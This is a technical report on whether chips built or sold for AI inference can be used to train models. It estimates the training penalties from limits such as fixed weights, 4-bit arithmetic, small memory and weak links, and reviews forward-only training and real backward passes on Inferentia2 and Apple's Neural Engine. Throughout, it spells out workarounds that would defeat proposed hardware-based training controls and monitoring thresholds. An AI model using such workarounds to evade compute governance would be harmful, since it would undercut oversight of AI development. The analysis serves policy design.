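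Adapters also avoid the product Xᵀ · dY, which such a chip would have to run on the small multipliers meant for attention. The remaining large products, XW and dY · Wᵀ, both use stored weights, and the gradients for A and B need little extra work. A designer would therefore have to ensure that the weight circuits cannot multiply by Wᵀ and that a user cannot load the transposed weights as if they were another model.

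The main multipliers must also be unable to read weights from anywhere but the weight memory. If they can read from the memory that holds the KV cache, an engineer can keep the changing weights there and bypass the slow weight memory. The slowness must also be physical. If software imposes it, as when Apple's tools compile a model's weights into the program, other software may remove it.

How much slow rewriting hinders training thus depends on how rarely a run can update the main weights and still learn well, and researchers can keep finding ways to update them less often. Better software cannot make the memory faster, so a rewrite delay of a day or more would leave a designer some margin, but a limit of a few thousand rewrites would leave very little.

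### Low-precision arithmetic

A chip that calculates with only a few bits per number seems like a natural inference-only chip, because rounding harms training much more than inference. Nvidia tested how far this holds in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), using its own 4-bit format.

A four-bit number in NVFP4 can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. NVFP4 divides each matrix into blocks of 16 numbers and gives every block an 8-bit scale factor to cover a useful range. If the largest number in a block is 0.012, the scale factor is about 0.002, and the block can represent 0, ±0.001, ±0.002, ±0.003, ±0.004, ±0.006, ±0.008 and ±0.012. A 32-bit scale factor also applies to the whole matrix.

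Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in this 4-bit format, and trained the same model in an 8-bit format for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was better on average at mathematics but about three points worse at writing code, a gap that Nvidia suspects is partly noise in the tests.

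Several techniques made this possible. One is to round gradients up or down at random. For example, the chip rounds 2.3 to 2 with 70% probability and to 3 with 30% probability. The results average out to 2.3, so small signals aren't lost. Another technique mixes groups of 16 numbers together before the chip calculates the weight gradients, which spreads out extreme values that would otherwise dominate a block.

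But the run was not 4-bit throughout. Nvidia kept these parts at 16 or 32 bits:

- about 16% of the linear layers (the ones that multiply by a matrix of weights), mostly at the end of the network
- the multiplications and softmax inside attention
- the layers that turn tokens into numbers at the start and back into tokens at the end, and the steps that keep activations at a steady scale
- the main copy of the weights, their gradients and the optimizer state

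Training broke down when Nvidia ran every linear layer in 4-bit precision, so a chip with only 4-bit arithmetic could not have directly followed Nvidia's training recipe.

A chip with only 4-bit circuits could still multiply larger numbers in pieces, much as people do long multiplication one digit at a time. A bfloat16 number has eight significant binary digits and a 4-bit number has two, so a program can split each bfloat16 number into four pieces and multiply every piece of one by every piece of the other, which takes 16 small multiplications instead of one. If 84% of the work in the linear layers runs at 4 bits and the other 16% takes 16 times as long, the total is 3.4 times as long as an all-4-bit run. Nvidia's GB200 chips, which have 16-bit circuits, do 16-bit multiplications at a quarter of their 4-bit speed, so the same mixture takes them about 1.5 times as long. Leaving out the 16-bit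 circuits therefore makes this work take about 2.3 times as long, plus some overhead for adding up the pieces. The slowdown would be smaller with fewer 16-bit layers, and Nvidia found that training stayed stable with less than half as many.

Weight updates are an even smaller obstacle. In a training step of 4 million tokens, the matrix products take 24 million operations per weight, while the update takes perhaps 20. The server's ordinary processor could do the updates at full precision.

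Inference also needs some wide arithmetic. Attention and the final choice of a token are sensitive to rounding, and the results of 4-bit multiplications are added into long sums that need many more than 4 bits. This arithmetic is most of what Nvidia's method needs, so removing it all to prevent training would make a poor inference chip. Low precision was a barrier to training the networks of 2015, but software has since removed most of that barrier.

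### A small memory, and Groq's scheduled chips

Nvidia's 4-bit run saved time but very little memory. Training still took 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte or one byte for serving, because the main weights, gradients and two running averages were all kept at 32 bits. A designer could try to exploit this difference by giving a chip only enough memory to serve a model.

An 80 GB chip could hold the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits, plus a few conversations. Training the model requires 1,120 GB, which would take 14 such chips. That would not hinder a large training run, which would use thousands of chips anyway, each holding a small share. Activations also need space, but the chips can discard most of them and recalculate them during the backward pass. This adds a forward pass, so training takes 8 operations per weight per token instead of 6, or about 1.3 times as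 many.

A training run can also keep the optimizer state off the chips, because it uses that state only once per step. If 1,024 chips divide up 140 GB of combined gradients, each sends about 0.14 GB to its server's ordinary memory, which takes a few thousandths of a second. Better optimizers may also use less memory. To make memory a serious limit on training, a designer would have to limit each chip to less than about a gigabyte.

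Groq built chips like that for speed. According to Liu and colleagues, Groq's chips keep the weights in SRAM, the fast but bulky memory inside the chip, and follow a deterministic schedule. In most accelerators, circuits decide during the calculation when to fetch data and which operation to start next. Groq's compiler, the software that prepares a program for the chip, instead sets the time of every data movement and multiplication before the model runs. The chip then needs less control circuitry and never waits for data. Liu and colleagues put the energy efficiency of these and similar chips at 4 to 20 times that of general-purpose processors, so honest users gain from this design as long as the model fits in the SRAM.

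Fitting a large model takes a great many Groq chips. Nvidia, which made a $20 billion deal for Groq, combines Groq's chips with its own GPUs in a system called LPX. According to 凤凰网, running a trillion-weight model on LPX takes dozens of GPUs and at least 2,000 Groq chips, compared with about 50 Taalas chips. That is about half a billion weights per Groq chip, or 0.5 GB at 8 bits per weight.

At 16 bytes per weight, training the same model would take 32,000 Groq chips, before counting any activations. Moving the optimizer state to the servers and keeping only 16-bit weights and gradients on the chips would reduce this to 8,000. These are minimum cluster sizes and a poor guide to speed, since 8,000 chips also do more arithmetic than 2,000. But a group that could afford only a few hundred chips would have to train a much smaller model.

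The schedule is a weaker barrier to training than the memory. A backward pass is also a known sequence of matrix products, so a compiler can plan it in advance, as it does a forward pass. If Groq's compiler cannot do that, an engineer with enough time and knowledge of the chip could write one that does. Groq's chips would probably still be expensive to train on, as MIRI expects, but that is because a piece of silicon holds only so much memory, and Groq has a commercial reason to add more.

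### A fixed order of operations

Groq's schedule is software, whereas the start-up Etched has built a transformer's order of operations into the circuits of its Sohu chip. The weights can change, but the data always takes the same route through the attention and feed-forward layers.

Google is reportedly developing a similar chip. *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* (James, 2026) describes a server chip with part of the structure of Google's Gemini models etched into it. Google's engineers expect it to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as the latest TPUs. *Google Frozen chip* (Constantin, 2026) gives 2028 as the target date. An earlier version of the project would have made Gemini's weights permanent too. If Google can get most of the efficiency while keeping the model replaceable, other makers may prefer that compromise, which limits training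 much less than permanent weights do.

A chip that accepts any weights will also accept other numbers in their place. An engineer can calculate dY · Wᵀ by loading Wᵀ as a layer's weights and feeding in dY as the input, and can calculate Xᵀ · dY by loading dY as the weights and feeding in Xᵀ. The chip processes each backward product as it would a forward pass through a one-layer network.

A fixed route makes this wasteful, because the data has to pass through all the other steps too. The engineer would have to neutralise those steps, for example by setting their weights to zero so that they add nothing. In models like Llama, the feed-forward part consists of three matrices of roughly equal size and does about two-thirds of the arithmetic. If only one of the three could do something useful in each pass, about two-ninths of the chip's arithmetic would be useful, and training would take about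 4.5 times as long. These figures are only illustrative, because Etched has not published enough detail for a real estimate. The designer could make training harder by never letting intermediate values leave the chip. The engineer would then see only the model's outputs and would need a training method that works without a backward pass.

A fixed route puts honest users at a disadvantage when model designs change. Nvidia's 12-billion-weight test model, for instance, combines attention with another type of layer, called Mamba-2, so a chip wired for standard transformers probably could not run it. A lasting limit would have to keep blocking training while still letting the chip run new models. These aims conflict because each route a designer adds for future models gives an engineer another way to arrange the backward pass.

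### Few or no links to other chips

If every chip has to send the full gradient of a 70-billion-weight model over 100-gigabit Ethernet, a training step takes about 13 seconds instead of two, a penalty of about 6. Splitting the model between chips shrinks the problem. If each of 16 chips holds a sixteenth of the layers, it has to share only its own part of the gradient, which takes about 0.7 seconds. Activations must then travel from chip to chip, as they do in serving, and dX must travel back, but these are only about 16 KB per token each way. The penalty falls to about 1.3. It would fall further if each group of chips trained separately for 100 steps before comparing results, although the model might then learn somewhat less from each token. (Limits on the cables between groups of chips in a data centre rely on the same difference between tokens and gradients.)

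A much slower link would make these methods harder to use, but it would also affect serving. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. All the experts must stay in memory because any of them may be needed next, and Patel and Singh note that sending tokens to the right ones adds communication. A chip with no links could serve only models that fit inside it. Slow links affect hard-wired chips least, because each one holds many weights and passes on only activations.

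Combining several weak limits helps only modestly. A chip with only 4-bit arithmetic, little memory and Ethernet links would have a training penalty of roughly 2.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 3.9, if the effects simply multiplied. Better algorithms would cancel that in a little over a year. The penalties below come from the rough calculations above, since nobody has measured them on real chips.

| Limit | What the honest user gives up | Training penalty after workarounds | Could better software undo it? |
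|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent weights | Replacing or properly correcting the model | No practical way to train the main weights; adapters remain possible with other hardware | No |
| Weights that are slow to rewrite | An hour or a day at each change of model, and some efficiency | 2.7 times at an hour per rewrite, over 40 times at a day | Partly, by rewriting less often |
| Weight memory that wears out | Frequent changes of model | Small, if the memory survives a few thousand rewrites | Largely |
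| 4-bit arithmetic only | Some accuracy | About 2.3 times | Yes, and much of the work is done |
| Just enough memory for serving | Long conversations and larger models | About 1.3 times | Largely |
| Less than 1 GB per chip, as with Groq | Thousands of chips for a large model | Unknown, but training needs 4 to 16 times as many chips as serving | Partly, by storing less on the chip |
| Fixed order of operations | New types of model | Perhaps 4 or 5 times, more if intermediate values stay hidden | Partly |
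| Ethernet-speed links only | Speed on models spread over many chips | About 1.3 times | Yes |

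## Can a model be trained on a chip that only runs it forwards?

If a chip never releases its intermediate values, an engineer sees only the model's outputs and cannot run an ordinary backward pass. The engineer can still train the model in a cruder way, by changing the weights slightly at random, checking whether the model got better or worse, and adjusting the weights accordingly. Mathematicians call this zeroth-order optimization because it uses only the value of the error, not its derivative. It works well for adjusting a model that is already capable. There is little evidence on whether it can train a large model from scratch, and most of that evidence is discouraging.

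### Estimating a gradient from two forward passes

Let L(θ) be the error of a model with weights θ. The engineer picks a random direction z, moves the weights a small distance ε along it and runs the model, then moves them the same distance the other way and runs it again. The estimated gradient is

g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε × z

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, currently 1, and its error is (θ − 3)². With ε = 0.1 and z = 1, the two runs use weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and give errors of 3.61 and 4.41. The difference is −0.8, and dividing by 2ε = 0.2 gives −4. Calculus gives the same answer, 2 × (1 − 3) = −4.

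Estimating the gradient is harder with two weights. In the taxi network, the true gradient was −24 for the first weight and −4 for the second. If the engineer raises both weights, so that z = (1, 1), the error changes at a rate of −28, and the formula gives −28 for each. If the engineer raises the first and lowers the second, the rate is −24 + 4 = −20, and the estimate is (−20, +20), which has the wrong sign for the second weight. Each trial measures the slope along only one line, so it cannot show how much each weight contributed. The average of the two estimates is (−24, −4), the exact gradient.

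A model with more weights needs more trials for an equally accurate estimate. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) proves that for small nudges of this kind, the squared error of the estimate is (d − 1)/n times the squared length of the true gradient, where d is the number of weights and n the number of trials. With one trial, the error is as large as the gradient itself for a model with two weights, and the squared error is about 70 billion times the gradient's squared length for a model with 70 billion. The engineer can average over enormously many trials or take extremely small steps, but both are slow. Since each trial also takes more arithmetic in a larger model, the computation needed for an equally accurate step grows with the square of the number of weights.

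A single trial, however, takes less computation than an ordinary training step, because its two forward passes use 4 operations per weight per token instead of 6. Forward-only training would therefore take less computation than ordinary training if there were a way to keep the number of trials down.

### Fine-tuning with forward passes alone

This is possible when the model has already learned most of what it needs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MeZO that uses one trial per step. A direction z has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing it would double the memory needed. MeZO stores only the seed of the random number generator and recreates z from it each time, so fine-tuning needs no more memory than inference. On one 80 GB GPU, MeZO could tune a model with 30 billion weights, compared with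 2.7 billion for the usual method with Adam.

Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to fine-tune a 13-billion-weight model on 11 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with 1,000 examples of each. MeZO's best result from three variants was within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or above it, on 7 of the tasks. On its worst task, it scored 69.6%, against 83.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. It needed 20,000 steps instead of 625, though each step was much faster. For a 30-billion-weight model it used half as many GPU-hours as Adam, though they say this saving depends heavily on the software. *AGZO* (2026) shows a similar gap on a one-billion-weight model. The average score was 0.593 before tuning, 0.703 with MeZO and 0.738 with ordinary gradients, so MeZO achieved about three-quarters of the gain from ordinary gradients.

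Evolution strategies use more trials per step. The engineer makes a population of randomly altered copies of the model, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* with only 30 copies per step, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard gradient-based reinforcement learning methods. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings.

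That advantage did not survive a replication. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. Two of the models they tested on Countdown also appear in the original study:

| Accuracy on Countdown | Evolution strategies, Qiu | Best GRPO, Qiu | Evolution strategies, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
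|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Evolution strategies did about as well as before, or better. GRPO did far better than before, which suggests that the original study compared evolution strategies with a weak version of GRPO. Over four tasks and two models, GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by four points or less. Losses this narrow are nearly as strong evidence as wins would be that a forward-only chip can fine-tune a model.

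Abdi and colleagues also found that training a model on Countdown with evolution strategies lowered its score on a test of common sense by about 10% from its best, while the model trained with GRPO kept its score. Evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

Populations are inefficient to run on a chip because each copy has different weights, so the chip cannot read a weight once and use it for many inputs. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this with a method called EGGROLL. It makes each copy by adding the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix, as a low-rank adapter does. The chip multiplies all the inputs by the shared weights and then adds a small correction for each copy. A serving system does the same work when many customers each have their own adapter. EGGROLL ran at up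 to 91% of the speed of plain inference. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, a model with 14 billion weights improved from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model was recurrent, so it needed no KV cache, which left memory for more copies. On transformers, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

The low-rank alterations reduce the computing resources needed for each trial, but not the number of trials. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates that the noise for a matrix with m rows and n columns still grows with m × n. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank-1 alterations produce about 0.1% more noise than fully random ones.

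The experiments above all ran on ordinary GPUs. *QScheduler* (Domingues do Amaral, Demaj and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on a real inference chip, a small STMicroelectronics accelerator that works in 8-bit integers and does not support a backward pass. The fine-tuning followed a warm-up on another computer. The accelerator ran the forward passes, and the ordinary processor beside it made the random changes and updated the weights.

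Their simulations were less accurate with integers than with floating point, because the smallest possible nudge in integers is one unit of the number format, which makes the estimates noisier. With 4 trials per step, a classifier of satellite images reached 28.7% accuracy in integers and 75.5% in floating point. With 1,024 trials, it reached 86.1% and 90.9%. Forward-only training at low precision therefore needs more trials, but these can make up most of the lost accuracy.

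### Why a trained model is easier to improve

Surprisingly, 30 trials are enough for billions of weights, apparently because most changes to a trained model hardly affect its performance on any one task.

The one-weight example shows this if we add another 999,999 weights that don't affect the error. Every nudge now changes a million weights, but the difference between the two runs still depends only on the first, and the estimate for that weight is still −4. The other weights drift at random, harmlessly. One trial is enough, although the formula for noise seems to imply that about a million are needed.

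Malladi and colleagues proved a more general version. If the error curves sharply in only a few directions, the slowdown depends on roughly how many such directions there are (the "effective rank"), not on the number of weights. Measuring the effective rank of a large model would have taken too much computation, so they assumed it was low, citing earlier work in which people fine-tuned language models by adjusting fewer than 200 numbers. They also assumed that the model had already been trained at length on something close to the new task. In line with this, MeZO worked only when they phrased the examples as prompts, which make a task resemble the model's pre-training text.

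*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning, the weights move 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in a useful one. The noise formula gives about the same ratio for 7 billion weights and 30 trials, since √(7 billion / 30) is roughly 15,000. The extra movement does little harm as long as the error barely changes in those directions. But this is true only of the error on the task that the engineer is scoring, which may be why the models trained on Countdown got worse at other things.

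Better models also seem to need fewer trials, although their size alone would suggest they need more. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 0.5 billion weights eventually got worse with populations of 8 or 16 but kept improving with 32 or 64. Population size mattered less for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The number of trials needed also depends on the kind of score. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that MeZO can work with one trial because the error it uses as a score changes smoothly with the weights. When the score is only right or wrong, two slightly different copies usually get the same score, in which case the engineer learns nothing from comparing them.

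*Neural Thickets* (2026) claims that good weight settings are so common near those of a large pre-trained model that step-by-step search is unnecessary. Its method makes random changes to the weights, keeps the few altered models that perform best and combines their answers by vote. The results are competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. In small models, helpful random changes are extremely rare.

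Two later studies weaken this claim. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search on GSM8K, with 300 alterations at each of several sizes. Some of the 20 best alterations still helped on new questions in 12 of 18 models, but on average only about 4 of the 20 did. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original gains, then matched or beat them on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights. They added a random bias to the model's score for each possible next token, and kept the selection and the voting. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing among varied answers, which would be possible even on a chip whose weights nobody can change.

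*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that searching all of a large language model's weights is "ineffective and unstable", and that the engineer must first narrow the search to a small set of promising directions. The replication by Abdi and colleagues is hard to reconcile with "ineffective", but the forgetting they found is a good reason to narrow the search.

### Training a model from scratch

An untrained model has no existing skills to adjust, and far more of its weights have to change in specific ways. Sarkar and colleagues still trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. It had six layers, used 8-bit integers throughout, and learned to predict text one character at a time. Their largest population had 1,048,576 members and ran on a single GPU.

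The model trained with only forward passes reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained with a backward pass, reached 3.58. The forward-only run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison also favours the forward-only model, because the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent on small batches instead of Adam. Forward-only training did much worse with a population of 2, which is close to MeZO.

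Chaubard and colleagues used about 80,000 GPU-hours on a broader study, with models of only about 8 million weights. When they gave each method about 150 GPU-hours, a single network trained with 1,024 trials per step did no better than one trained with 64, because its steps were more accurate but took longer, so it completed fewer of them. Their version of EGGROLL did worse than both. The best result came from splitting the network into two halves that trained separately on different kinds of text. A nudge to one half then adds no noise to the other half's score, but the halves cannot learn from each other. It is unknown whether the benefit would still outweigh that loss in a model thousands of times larger.

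Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*. They trained a model with 355 million weights from scratch, once with a forward-only method like MeZO and once with AdamW, a common version of Adam. AdamW brought the loss below 3.0, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The forward-only run stalled near 8.5, equivalent to choosing among about 4,900. It made essentially no progress after the first few thousand steps, so running it longer would not have helped. They did not try a very large population, so the result does not rule out that approach.

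Ma and colleagues also measured how closely each estimate matched the direction of the true gradient, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For random directions the typical value is √(2/πd), where d is the number of weights being trained, which is about 0.00004 for this model. When they fine-tuned an adapter with 790,000 weights instead, the value was about 0.0009, roughly 20 times higher.

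*EA4LLM* (2025) is more optimistic and describes the method as a practical route to pre-training. It reports a steady fall in loss for models with up to 32 billion weights, mostly using populations of 30. A falling loss is weak evidence on its own, since the loss in the failed run also fell at first.

### What forward-only training means for chip design

Forward-only training gets around most of the weaker limits on chips. It needs no more memory than inference, it can work with integers, and it needs only the model's outputs. It also needs very little communication between chips. If every chip can recreate the random directions from shared seeds, the chips only have to exchange scores. Malladi and colleagues calculate that a record of all 20,000 steps of fine-tuning a 66-billion-weight model would take less than 0.1 MB, whereas one ordinary gradient for that model takes more than 100 GB.

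The remaining obstacle is the number of trials required. Fine-tuning requires few enough that removing the backward pass would give little protection. However, the runs published so far are small. Even at 10^15 operations per second per GPU, the 12-hour run on 32 GPUs would total about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, well below the 10^22 at which MIRI's draft agreement would begin monitoring. Nobody has shown that evolution strategies can replace gradients in post-training at the scale of a frontier company.

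The lack of a backward pass could be a strong barrier to pre-training. If the 180-fold penalty for a tiny model grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would be 180,000-fold for a model a thousand times larger. Better algorithms that cut the compute needed threefold each year would take about 11 years to cancel that, longer than most chips stay in service. This is a crude extrapolation from one experiment, and a method that found the few directions that matter early in training could overturn it. It also assumes that the chip cannot do a backward pass, which is false for any chip that lets users load arbitrary numbers as weights and read out the results.

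Forward-only chips may also help ordinary accelerators train models. Ma and colleagues had one training machine calculate exact gradients while simulated serving machines used random nudges to estimate the curvature of the error. The curvature helps set the size of each weight's step, and a noisy estimate is good enough for that. For a model with 770 million weights, this cut the time to reach a given loss from 7.5 hours to 3.9. The serving machines did 1,024 extra forward passes at every step, so the method is wasteful unless they would otherwise be idle. A country with a few ordinary accelerators and many inference-only chips might accept the waste. Slow links between the machines would slow the training, because at each step the training machine has to send the current weights and receive an estimate as large as a gradient.

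A chip with permanent weights and a small rewritable adapter, such as Taalas's HC1, blocks pre-training much more firmly, but an engineer could still use forward-only methods to train the adapter on the chip. MeZO worked about as well on adapters as on whole models. Suppose a run takes 20,000 steps, each with two passes over 16 examples of 400 tokens. That is 256 million tokens, which the HC1 could process in a little over four hours at 17,000 tokens a second. If the chip returned only text and no probabilities, the engineer could score the answers as right or wrong, with some loss of accuracy.

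An ordinary backward pass may be possible on such chips too. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes how a phone's inference chip can calculate dY · Wᵀ from the weights it already holds. The resulting adapters scored within about one percentage point of adapters trained on a GPU. A forward-only method would still work on a hard-wired chip without the circuits for that product, as long as the adapter was rewritable. Removing the adapter would stop both methods, but would also take away the owner's main way of correcting the model.

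## Have chips sold for inference been used for training?

Engineers have run an ordinary backward pass on at least two widely used chips offered for inference, Amazon's Inferentia2 and Apple's Neural Engine. Training a small model cost less on Inferentia2 than on Amazon's training chip. Apple's engine trained models slowly, but software caused much of the delay, and programmers have removed some of that delay.

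### Training on Amazon's Inferentia2

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out servers that contain chips it designs. In 2022 it released Trainium1 for training and Inferentia2 for inference. AWS's product page for the Inferentia2 servers, *Amazon EC2 Inf2 Instances*, describes them as "purpose built for deep learning (DL) inference".

In August 2023 an engineer trained the same small vision transformer, an image model, on Trainium1 and Inferentia2 (Rand 2023, *Deep Studying Coaching on AWS Inferentia*, a garbled repost of *Deep Learning Training on AWS Inferentia*). The Trainium1 servers were faster, but the Inferentia2 servers did about 39% more training per dollar when each server had one chip, and their advantage was larger on bigger servers. For the one-chip servers, the training penalty was therefore about 0.72 (1 / 1.39), meaning that training cost about 28% less on Inferentia2.

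Some of that discount may come from Amazon's pricing, since server rent depends on what customers will pay as well as on what the chip costs to make. The experiment used random noise as images, so it measured how fast the chips could train, not how well the model learned. Rand warned that other models might run on one chip and fail on the other. At the time, Amazon's software could run convolutional networks, an older kind of image model, but could not yet train them.

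*AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, a follow-up by Rand using software from late 2024, shows how much training speed depends on tuning. Rand trained a similar model on a single Inferentia2 chip, at first at 252 images a second. Smaller batches raised this to 266, converting every number to bfloat16 raised it to 395, and sending the images to the chip ten batches at a time raised it to 1,027. Setting the compiler for transformers raised it to 1,093, more than four times the starting speed. An inspector who tested the chip with its default settings would have overestimated the training penalty by the same factor.

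The final speed is high for any chip. A vision transformer of this kind has about 86 million weights and turns each image into 197 tokens. At 6 operations per weight per token, training takes about 0.1 trillion operations per image, so the chip was doing roughly 110 trillion operations a second, nearly 60% of its rated speed. A large training run would achieve a lower percentage because its chips have to wait for one another, but the arithmetic units of this inference chip can evidently run a backward pass efficiently.

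### Two links instead of four

The reason is that Amazon hardly changed the chip. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describe Inferentia2 and Trainium1 as nearly identical, except that Inferentia2 has two ports for links to other chips and Trainium1 has four. Amazon's specifications agree. The chip figures below come from AWS's *Inferentia2 Architecture* and AWS's *Trainium Architecture*, and the server figures from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Inf2 Architecture* and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1/Trn1n Architecture*. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

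| | Inferentia2 | Trainium1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 190 | 190 |
| 32-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Memory | 32 GiB | 32 GiB |
| Memory bandwidth | 820 GiB/s | 820 GiB/s |
| Ports for links to other chips | 2 | 4 |
| Link bandwidth per chip, standard large server | 192 GiB/s | 384 GiB/s |
| Most chips in one server | 12, in a ring | 16, in a grid |

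Gadi Hutt, of the Amazon division that designs the chips, explained the choice in The Next Platform's *How AWS Can Undercut Nvidia With Homegrown AI Compute Engines*. Amazon kept the full memory bandwidth because generating text depends on it, and saved money on the links between chips instead. In serving, each chip only has to pass its results to the next one, so a ring is enough. In training, each chip exchanges data with all the others, so it benefits from extra links that shorten the route.

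Inside one server, Inferentia2's missing links should make little difference. Suppose a model has 1 billion weights and each chip trains on 10,000 tokens per step. At 40% of the chip's top speed, the arithmetic takes about 0.8 seconds. The chips also have to send 2 GB of gradients around the ring nearly twice, once to add them up and once to distribute the totals. Sending 4 GB takes about 20 milliseconds over Inferentia2's links and 10 over Trainium1's, so the step takes about 1% longer on Inferentia2.

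The links between chips cannot explain any difference in speed between the one-chip servers in the 2023 experiment either, because a single chip does not use them. The ordinary processor that prepares the images is a likelier cause. Amazon gives the smallest Trainium1 server eight virtual processors and the smallest Inferentia2 server four.

Large models are harder to train because their training state does not fit in one server. Twelve Inferentia2 chips have enough memory for the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a model with about 25 billion weights, with no room left for activations. A bigger model has to be spread over several servers, and the connections between servers are much slower than those within one. Even a standard Trainium1 server shares 800 gigabits a second among 16 chips, or about 6 GB a second each, compared with the 50 GB a second that Patel and colleagues give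 for an H100.

They say weak networking and software bugs kept both Amazon chips, Inferentia2 and Trainium1, from competing in training large generative models. Amazon instead used the chips to train simpler models, such as ones that detect credit card fraud, and to serve models for itself and for Anthropic. They judge Trainium1, Amazon's training chip, to be better at serving generative models than at training them. Most of the obstacles to a frontier training run on Inferentia2 therefore also existed on Trainium1.

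A rule based on what a chip is sold for can treat similar chips differently. An export rule that banned training chips and permitted inference chips would have blocked Trainium1 but allowed Inferentia2, although the two have the same arithmetic speed and the same memory.

Using many chips can also make up for a good deal of inefficiency. According to Patel and colleagues, more than 80,000 of the two chips powered a shopping assistant during Amazon's Prime Day sale in 2024. At 10% of its top speed, a fleet of that size would do the 6.3 × 10^24 operations used to train Llama 3 70B in about seven weeks. Nobody has shown that it could reach 10% on a model that large, and the chips may well have been in several data centres. But the run could take considerably longer than seven weeks and still be practical.

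### A backward pass on Apple's Neural Engine

Inferentia2 is an easy case because it is almost a training chip already. Apple designed its Neural Engine to run vision, speech and language models on phones and laptops using little power. The engine is a section of the main chip, next to the ordinary processor (CPU) and the graphics processor (GPU). Apple has included one in its iPhone chips since 2017 and its Mac chips since 2020.

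*Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026), a study based on measurements and on analysis of Apple's software, reports that developers can reach the engine only through Apple's Core ML framework, which selects the processor that does the work. An app can fine-tune a model through Core ML, but the backward pass runs on the GPU or the CPU. Bryngelson also searched the engine's compiler and found no backward operations.

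A chip does not need special hardware for the backward pass, because both of the matrix products involved, dX (the gradient for a layer's inputs) and dW (the gradient for its weights), are ordinary matrix multiplications. *ANE Training*, a 2026 project by a developer who goes by maderix, trained two language models on a computer with Apple's M4 chip. The chip's Neural Engine computed the forward pass and dX, while the CPU computed dW and ran the optimizer. A training step took 91 milliseconds for the model with 109 million weights and 412 milliseconds for the one with 596 million.

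The developer concludes that "the barrier has always been software support, not hardware capability". But the same project page says that the engine worked at only about 5 to 9% of its top speed, that many small operations still ran on the CPU, and that the method does not replace GPUs for anything larger than a small research model.

The engine could compute dW, even though the project leaves it to the CPU. Computing dW only requires multiplying one changing matrix by another, and the engine already does this because the project feeds it the weights as part of its input.

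Bryngelson went further and ran the whole training loop on the engine, including the weight gradients and the optimizer. The hardest part was the weight gradient of a convolution, an operation that slides a small grid of weights across an image. The engine has no suitable operation for computing this gradient, so the program rearranges the image data into a matrix and does an ordinary multiplication, which takes extra computation. For a list of common operations, the direction of the engine's gradients matched that of the exact ones to four decimal places. The study's companion software, ANEForge, is open source and covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the Adam optimizer.

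After 300 steps, a small network trained this way to recognise handwritten digits got 90.8% of the test images right on an M1 chip and 90.7% on an M5. Training on the engine was no faster than on the CPU or GPU. Each task sent to the engine takes at least 0.23 milliseconds, long enough for nearly 3 billion operations at full speed, and such a small network needs fewer than that per task. A larger model would waste less of the engine's time.

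### Weights that only seemed to be fixed

Apple's compiler builds a model's weights into the program, so new weights normally require a new program. This looks like another barrier to training because the software, in effect, makes weight memory slow to rewrite.

Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, trained a language model with 110 million weights on an M4 Max, a faster version of the M4. At first, each step took about 0.9 seconds of computing and 4.2 seconds of recompiling. Kumaresan then found a way to replace the weights without recompiling the program, which cut the delay from 4.2 seconds to 0.49. The whole step fell from 5.1 seconds to 1.3, and 1,000 steps took 22 minutes instead of about 85. *ANE Training* has no recompiling delay because it passes in the weights with the input.

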